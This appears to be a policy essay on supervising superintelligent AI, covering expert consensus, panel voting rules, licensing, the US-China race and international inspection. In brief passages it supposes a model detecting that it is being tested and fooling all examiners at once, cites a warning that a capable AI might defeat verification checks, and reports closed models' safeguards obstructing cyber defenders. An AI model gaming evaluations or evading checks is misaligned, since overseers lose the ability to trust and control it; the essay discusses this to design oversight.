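AI assistants are safest to rely on where a person can check their findings. A human tester can run a jailbreak that an assistant finds to see whether it works, but has to trust a report that there are none. Examiners can therefore use AI systems freely to search for faults, but should be much more cautious about accepting a finding that a model has none, particularly when the same developer made both systems.

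### What would count as scientific consensus?

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, published the Statement on Superintelligence on 22 October 2025. It calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is a "broad scientific consensus" that developers will do so safely and keep the system under control, and until the public strongly supports the project. Hardin (2026), in *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, lists Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and five Nobel laureates among the first signatories, along with Steve Bannon and Prince Harry. In the institute's own poll, 64% of Americans agreed that nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable.

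Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who signed the Statement, described it as a demand for adequate safety measures and not a ban in the usual sense. Dean Ball, the former White House official, objected that he did not see how existing research could continue if developers had to prove safety first, as Mowshowitz recounts in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*. The physicist Max Tegmark, who heads the institute, replied that people rightly called for an end to child labour before anyone had defined "child" or "labour". That is a fair defence of a public appeal, but a law would need definitions because somebody would have to decide when the prohibition ended.

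**Who counts as a scientist?** Machine learning researchers know how models work and security engineers understand containment, but neither group is expert in how institutions fail. Excluding the staff of AI companies, who have the most to gain from approval, would leave the vote to people who have not seen much of the evidence. For example, METR concluded in a review published on 5 November that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. But Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most useful, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), so other scientists can't check the conclusion.

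Counting signatures can't measure consensus, because people who disagree don't sign. Surveys are better, but the answers depend on the wording. When Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in 2023, between 38% and 51% saw at least a 10% chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction, depending on how the question was phrased. Only about 15% of those invited took part, and people with strong views may have been more likely to answer.

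Discussion doesn't necessarily bring experts closer together. The Forecasting Research Institute had 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics discuss the subject for about eight weeks. At the end, the worried group's median estimate of the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 was 20%, and the sceptics' was 0.12%. If two examiners began equally far apart about a particular model, at 20% and 0.12%, a pass on the better test in the example above would lower their estimates to 5% and about 0.03%.

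The Statement asks for agreement about what developers will do with a system nobody has built, whereas climate scientists reached their consensus after decades of measuring the planet. Mowshowitz, who signed the Statement, doubts that anyone can ever prove a superintelligent system safe and would settle for reducing the risk to an acceptable level, but what level is acceptable is a political question.

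The condition, read strictly, may therefore never be met, which some signatories would welcome. It becomes more workable if, by law, scientists are asked narrower questions, such as whether independent teams have reproduced the evidence that a containment system works, and the developer must give the scientists that evidence. In September, OpenAI took a position close to the Statement's, saying that whether to proceed with fully autonomous self-improvement must depend on preserving human control and on "informed democratic choices", according to Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks, urges to set global rules*. The company did not say who would judge whether those conditions had been met.

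### How should a divided panel decide?

When a panel of experts disagrees, its decision may depend on how it combines its members' views. Suppose nine scientists estimate the chance that a model will cause a catastrophe, and the law allows at most 1%. Six say 0.1%, two say 5% and one says 20%. The model passes by a majority vote of six to three, but fails if the panel averages the estimates, which gives 3.4%. Majority voting ignores how worried the minority is. Averaging gives great weight to the member who said 20%, who may have noticed something the others missed or may be wrong.

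The number of objections needed to block a model also matters. In the table below, each of the nine members independently has a 50% chance of recognising a dangerous model and a 5% chance of wrongly objecting to a safe one.

| Objections needed to block a model | Dangerous models blocked | Safe models blocked |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 9 | 99.8% | 37% |
| 2 of 9 | 98% | 7% |
| 3 of 9 | 91% | 0.8% |
| 5 of 9 (simple majority) | 50% | Less than 0.01% |

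On these figures, a majority rule misses half of the dangerous models, while a single veto blocks more than a third of the safe ones. Requiring two or three objections to block a model works much better than either. But this advantage depends on the members making different mistakes. If all nine read the same test results and the model had detected that it was being tested, they would probably all be wrong together, and no voting rule would help. A panel should therefore include people who look at different evidence, such as one who studies the model's internal calculations and another who reads its logs.

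OpenAI's draft guidelines for training work more like a set of vetoes. They call for written dissents and for approval by the research lead, the head of safety and the chief scientist. Mowshowitz would also require approval from the board and the technical staff. The three managers share an employer and most of their information, so their approvals are less independent than they appear. The written dissents may be more valuable, because an outside examiner who read them would know where to look first.

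The number of members needed to raise an objection should also depend on what the objection leads to. If it only delays a model for further tests, a false alarm does little harm, and two or three members should be enough. The EU's scientific panel needs a majority to issue a qualified alert, which is only a warning. The support of 20 members is already enough for a document request, and the same threshold would suit alerts better.

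## What would supervision cost, and can one country do it alone?

When examiners hold back a safe model, the delay costs its developer money and makes its users wait. The review itself costs little by comparison. Suppose a review costs $5 million and delays by a month a model that would earn $6 billion a year. The delay postpones $500 million of revenue, a hundred times the cost of the review, and the developer permanently loses some of that revenue if customers choose a rival's model in the meantime. Most objections to supervision therefore concern delay, or the power officials gain from being able to impose it.

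### Do licences protect the largest companies?

A fixed cost takes up a larger share of a small company's budget. A $5 million review is 0.05% of the budget of a developer that spends $10 billion on AI, and 5% for one that spends $100 million. The large company also has other models to sell while it waits for the review. *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) notes that a few well-funded companies could most easily meet the safety regime that OpenAI and Anthropic are asking governments for. This fits Stigler's view that industries often want to be regulated.

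The FRONTIER Act's thresholds mostly answer this objection, because they are high enough that probably only a handful of developers would have to retain a licensed examiner. If an examiner cost $20 million a year, that would be at most 0.6% of what any of these developers spends on AI. A start-up that spent $200 million on a single large training run would only have to publish reports and disclose incidents.

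The objection is stronger against the pause in the Sanders–Casar bill, which applies from 10^25 operations regardless of the developer's size. A training run of 1.8 × 10^25 operations takes about 12.5 million processor-hours, or $25 million at $2 an hour, which many start-ups can raise. During the pause, a newcomer could not train a competing model, while established companies might keep selling their existing ones. Fixed fines also favour large companies, since the minimum fine in Warner's S. 5061 could bankrupt a small developer but would have little effect on a large one.

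Developers of open models can't monitor, modify or disconnect copies that other people have downloaded, so they would fail any licence condition that requires such control, however careful they were. Clément Delangue, who runs Hugging Face, told the UN Security Council in September that his staff had tried to fight July's attack with closed American models, but the models' safeguards got in the way. They used an open Chinese model instead. He thinks the greater danger is that a few companies and countries will control AI. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) argues more broadly that restricting access may undermine the safety it is meant to protect.

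Developers could solve part of Delangue's problem by giving verified defenders closed models with fewer restrictions, but defenders would still depend on a few companies. A regulator could also compare each open model with those anyone can already download. Blocking a model that adds no new dangerous ability would achieve almost nothing, so the regulator could reserve strict review for the few models that add one.

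### Will a rival state pull ahead?

Jay Clayton, who chairs the Super Intelligence Force, argues that "the risk of not being first is high". According to The News International's *Trump's Super Intelligence Force*, he means that falling behind would increase the danger from adversaries, known and unknown. If an adversary acquired an AI system that could break into American networks before the United States had a defence, the months spent on reviews would have made the country less safe.

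How much of its lead a country would lose depends on which stage of development the review delays. While officials examine a finished model, its developer can train the next one, so the lead inside the laboratory hardly changes. A licence to build would delay the start of each new model. Suppose each generation of models takes six months and the licence adds one more. The supervised country then needs seven months for progress that takes its rival six, so it loses a month of its lead every seven months. A six-month lead would last three and a half years, or a year and a half if each licence took three months.

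This calculation assumes that the rival progresses independently. Rob Wiblin, who hosts the 80,000 Hours podcast, thinks it entirely possible that the Chinese government is stealing model weights from American companies. If so, faster American development also speeds up China's, and a licence that required companies to secure their weights might protect the lead better than moving faster would. The lead also depends on access to chips. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* reports that the Commerce Department tightened restrictions on China on 16 November, and that the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said China was probably "many years behind" in making its own chips. He was defending his government's policy, but if he is right, there is more time for reviews than Clayton's remark suggests.

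Winning the race is also worth little if the winner can't control the superintelligence it builds. According to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, Alexandr Wang, whose company is competing, wrote in November that he finds it hard to imagine humanity keeping control of a superintelligence a thousand times more capable than people in every field.

An opinion article on Common Dreams treats the race as a collective-action problem, in which each side speeds up only because the other does, and says that countries solve such problems through agreements with monitoring and enforcement. That is a good argument for negotiating, but it doesn't reduce the disadvantage of slowing down alone. The article also criticizes Washington for not having offered Beijing a verifiable agreement. For now, the case for American supervision is strongest for reviews that take a few weeks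 and let development continue, and weaker for a long pause that China doesn't share.

### Can the state be trusted with the power to refuse?

A government that could approve, withhold or seize superintelligence might become more dangerous than any company. Rulers have always needed soldiers and officials, who sometimes refuse orders. A sufficiently capable AI could do much of their work, and a government could keep it for itself by denying everyone else a licence. Hawley and Blumenthal's S. 2938 includes nationalisation among the options for officials to study. The Common Dreams article, which calls for compulsory licensing, warns that it must not become "a lever for any administration to extract favors", such as unrestricted military access to models.

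Courts have stopped seizures before. In April 1952 President Truman took over most of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike during the Korean War. Within eight weeks the Supreme Court ruled that he lacked the authority, largely because Congress had not given it to him. A licensing law that let officials take custody of a dangerous model could weaken this protection, because it would supply the authority that Truman lacked. Congress would therefore need to say explicitly that the power to stop a model does not include the power to use it.

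The legislature can also put time limits on emergency powers. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary of Commerce could keep renewing an emergency order without asking Congress. A stricter law would make an order expire unless Congress voted to extend it. Expiry has to be the default because, under a 1983 Supreme Court decision, Congress can cancel an executive decision only by passing a law, which the president can veto.

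Dividing authority among agencies would help if it separated those that examine models from those that want to use them. In 1974 Congress broke up the Atomic Energy Commission so that the body licensing reactors no longer promoted them. Warner's S. 5061 would do the opposite by giving model weights to the NSA, which breaks into foreign computers and would have an obvious use for a model that is good at hacking. A civilian agency could hold the weights instead, encrypted so that two separate offices had to combine their keys before anyone could run the model.

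A government determined to ignore its own laws could bypass all of these checks. But having no licensing law wouldn't stop the state from intervening, as the restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5 showed. It would also leave the most capable systems under the control of a few company executives, whom voters can't remove.

### Should governments supervise something they ought to prohibit?

Other critics think supervision concedes too much to the companies. Miotti (2026), in *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*, urges governments to ban superintelligence now instead of waiting for another warning shot. Supporters of a ban can argue that a licence treats superintelligence as an acceptable product for any company that completes the required steps. Companies and investors then spend money expecting approval, which makes it harder for the government to refuse a licence.

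The Common Dreams article cites reports that Anthropic has committed at least $518 billion to computing over the next decade, about 80% of it non-cancellable, and is preparing to sell shares to the public. If a regulator refused permission after the sale, the company would still owe more than $400 billion, and pension savers would own part of it. The article uses these figures to argue for licensing before the shares go on sale, but an advocate of prohibition might see them as a reason to doubt that a licensing authority would refuse permission.

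In *How to not build AGI* (2025), Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, wants governments to prohibit a runaway to superintelligence and to manage the powerful general systems that already exist. The prohibition needs a clear definition and practical enforcement, whereas managing existing systems involves many grey areas and needs strong institutions. Aguirre would enforce limits partly through the chips, which could report their location, connect only to approved chips, and stop after a set amount of computing unless a regulator renewed its permission, which in practice would be a licence.

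Those who favour supervision reply that a ban also needs inspectors. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, would require member countries to accept continuous on-site checks of how declared computing centres used their chips. A technical body could also limit how fast the chips exchanged data. This would hinder large training runs much more than answering users' questions, because training requires thousands of chips to exchange results constantly, while small groups of chips can answer questions separately.

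A ban might use the same inspectors as licensing, but their task would be easier. They would have to establish how many chips a site had and what the chips were doing, but not whether a superintelligent system was safe, which is the judgement today's experts are least able to make. This is an advantage of banning the most extreme systems, though somebody would still have to decide where to set the threshold. A law that banned systems above the threshold and licensed those below it, as the Sanders–Casar bill would, could keep this advantage without leaving today's models unsupervised.

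### An atomic energy agency for AI

One country can supervise the developers on its own territory and those that want to sell there. The United States could do a lot alone, because it has most of the leading developers. But Aguirre points out that a developer can usually get around a local prohibition by moving. A ban, or any limit meant to outlast the American lead, would need other countries' cooperation.

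In May 2023 Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever proposed an international authority in OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence*. They compared it to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that countries do not divert nuclear material to weapons. The authority would cover projects above a threshold of capability or resources such as computing power. It could inspect systems, require audits, test whether systems met safety standards, limit how widely developers deployed them, and set security requirements. Companies could start meeting such requirements voluntarily. Individual countries would decide other questions, such as what an AI may say. The proposal did not explain how the authority would deal with a government that refused to comply.

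The IAEA has more ways to monitor countries than to make them comply. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) describes the methods in the table below and credits the agency with uncovering Iran's undeclared enrichment facilities and finding discrepancies in North Korea's declarations.

| What the IAEA does | Counterpart for AI | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps accounts of nuclear material | A register of advanced chips from the factory onwards | Chips already sold, smuggled or rented |
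| Visits declared sites and installs seals and cameras | Visits to data centres and continuous monitoring of how they use chips | Protecting the companies' secrets |
| Takes samples that reveal traces of past nuclear work | No close counterpart | A training run leaves no such residue, and anyone with the weights can copy them |
| Studies satellite images | Images of large buildings, cooling equipment and power lines | A small site looks like any other data centre |

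Chips are the best equivalent of uranium, because a few factories make the most advanced ones. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) suggests inspecting those factories to count the chips they produce. The records would have to be very accurate, because a small hidden group of chips could do a large run. A chip that sustains 4 × 10^14 operations per second completes about 1.3 × 10^22 in a year, so 8,000 of them could finish a run of 10^26 operations in that time. If the world had 10 million such chips, that would be 0.08% of them. At about 1.4 kilowatts each, including cooling, they would draw 11 megawatts, no more than an ordinary commercial data centre. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) therefore recommends tracking the chips instead of relying on finding the buildings that house them. It also warns that it may be very difficult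 to design checks that a highly capable AI could not defeat.

The IAEA can inspect a country only with that country's consent and can't enforce its findings alone, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026). Its board can report a violation to the UN Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can block action. North Korea refused a special inspection in 1993, left the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003 and tested a nuclear bomb in 2006. A right to inspect can also go unused. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets a member demand an inspection of another at short notice, but *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) reports that no such inspection has ever taken place.

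Another weakness of the comparison, and a more important one for AI, is that the IAEA's strictest inspections apply to countries that have promised not to build nuclear weapons. The United States and China are among the five recognised nuclear powers, and they let the agency inspect only civilian sites that they offer. An AI agency modelled on the IAEA would have to begin with these two countries, which have never accepted its strictest inspections. A closer precedent is New START, the nuclear treaty between the United States and Russia that expired in February 2026. It allowed each country to inspect the other's forces up to 18 times a year, although the inspections stopped in 2020.

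*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) responds to such doubts by noting that the IAEA's first safeguards covered only research and small power reactors, and that its inspections became intrusive over decades. An AI agency could grow in the same way, but it might not have decades, because chips and algorithms improve much faster than reactors did. The paper also discusses a proposal to certify whole jurisdictions instead of inspecting individual projects, much as the international aviation body checks national regulators. Each country could then keep its own inspectors, but every member would first need a competent regulator.

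### What have Washington and Beijing agreed?

Earlier talks between the United States and China achieved little. At a meeting in Switzerland in 2024, Chinese officials treated American worries about runaway AI as almost theoretical and turned to export controls, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026). That November the two countries did agree to keep AI out of the command and control of nuclear weapons. Trump's government at first showed little interest in continuing the talks, but changed its mind in spring 2026 after Anthropic's Mythos alarmed both governments.

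Bessent and the Chinese vice premier, He Lifeng, met in New York in September 2026 for what China's commerce ministry called the first dialogue on AI. At the White House later that week, Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to continue the talks and set up a channel to warn each other of serious AI incidents. InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026) notes that the White House did not say when the channel would start, which incidents it would cover or what each side would have to share. In November Bessent said he also expected the two countries to exchange practices for testing advanced models before release, according to the Russian state agency Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026).

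Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans must take part in any military decision that uses AI. VOA reports that no written statement after the talks included this, and TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* adds that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor the agreement. On 20 November Trump announced that he and Xi would create "joint guardrails" for AI, but KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) reports that he gave no details. He had told the Shenzhen summit that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI.

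By early December, the dialogue had produced promises but no limit on either country's models and no right to inspect them. The incident channel may be the most useful part, but governments can only share what they know. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the technology analyst Paul Triolo says that both countries would first need to require their own companies to report serious incidents, and then agree on when to tell each other. During the Hugging Face attack, an American official with a direct line to Beijing could not have explained the cause, because OpenAI didn't know it yet. International cooperation therefore depends partly on each country supervising its own companies.

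### Cooperation among AI institutes

Triolo suggests that the channel's technical staff could work in existing AI safety institutions, some of which already cooperate. In November 2024 nine countries and the EU launched a network of such institutes. Its members include the United States, Britain, Japan, Singapore and Kenya, but not China. They have tested some models together, partly to learn how different methods affect the results. The American and British institutes jointly tested a version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before their release in late 2024.

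Countries could save a great deal of money by sharing tests. If five countries each spent $24 million a year testing the same 40 models for one kind of behaviour, they would spend $120 million in total. One country could instead run the tests for $24 million and share the results. But the other four would have to trust tests they had not run, and a country whose own companies made the models might be tempted to soften a bad result. To reduce that risk, the countries could divide the models so that no institute was alone in testing those made by its own country's companies, and repeat a random sample of the tests.

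Secrecy limits this kind of cooperation too. The NSA's classified cyber test may be available to Britain and a few other close allies, but is unlikely to be available to the whole network. In June the White House halted most of CAISSI's published assessments, which left the other members with less public material to compare with their own findings.

### What do voters want?

American voters seem willing to accept some delay. Wiblin reports, without naming the pollsters, that four in five want the government to keep AI safety rules even if development slows down, including almost 80% of Republicans, and that 67% think AI is advancing too quickly, against 2% who say too slowly. The first result matches a Gallup survey from spring 2025, in which 80% chose keeping rules for AI safety and data security, even if AI develops more slowly, while 9% chose developing AI as quickly as possible, even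 with fewer rules.

That question mentions neither licences nor China. Someone who wants "rules" may have privacy in mind, and might answer differently if the question said that a rival country would take the lead. The Future of Life Institute asked more directly about superintelligence in its poll, but it campaigns for a prohibition. The November exit poll is also ambiguous. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) reports that 56% of voters called AI and data centres a "crucial or major factor" in their vote. That figure combines voters who fear losing control of AI with voters who are angry about electricity bills, and the same electorate passed more than 40 local and state measures to restrict data centres.

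Even a bill with public support could be vetoed by the president. According to Wiblin, Democrats will have 56 of the 100 seats in the new Senate and at least 250 of the 435 in the House. They would need four Republican senators to reach the 60 votes that most bills require. To override a veto they would need 67 senators and, if everyone voted, 290 representatives, or about 11 Republicans in the Senate and 40 in the House. Wiblin doubts they could find that many for a strong law today, though he thinks another shock like the Hugging Face attack might change that. He expects the slogan then to be "ban superintelligence", and he wants people to draft careful legislation beforehand, because the politicians who take up the subject after a shock will know much less about it.
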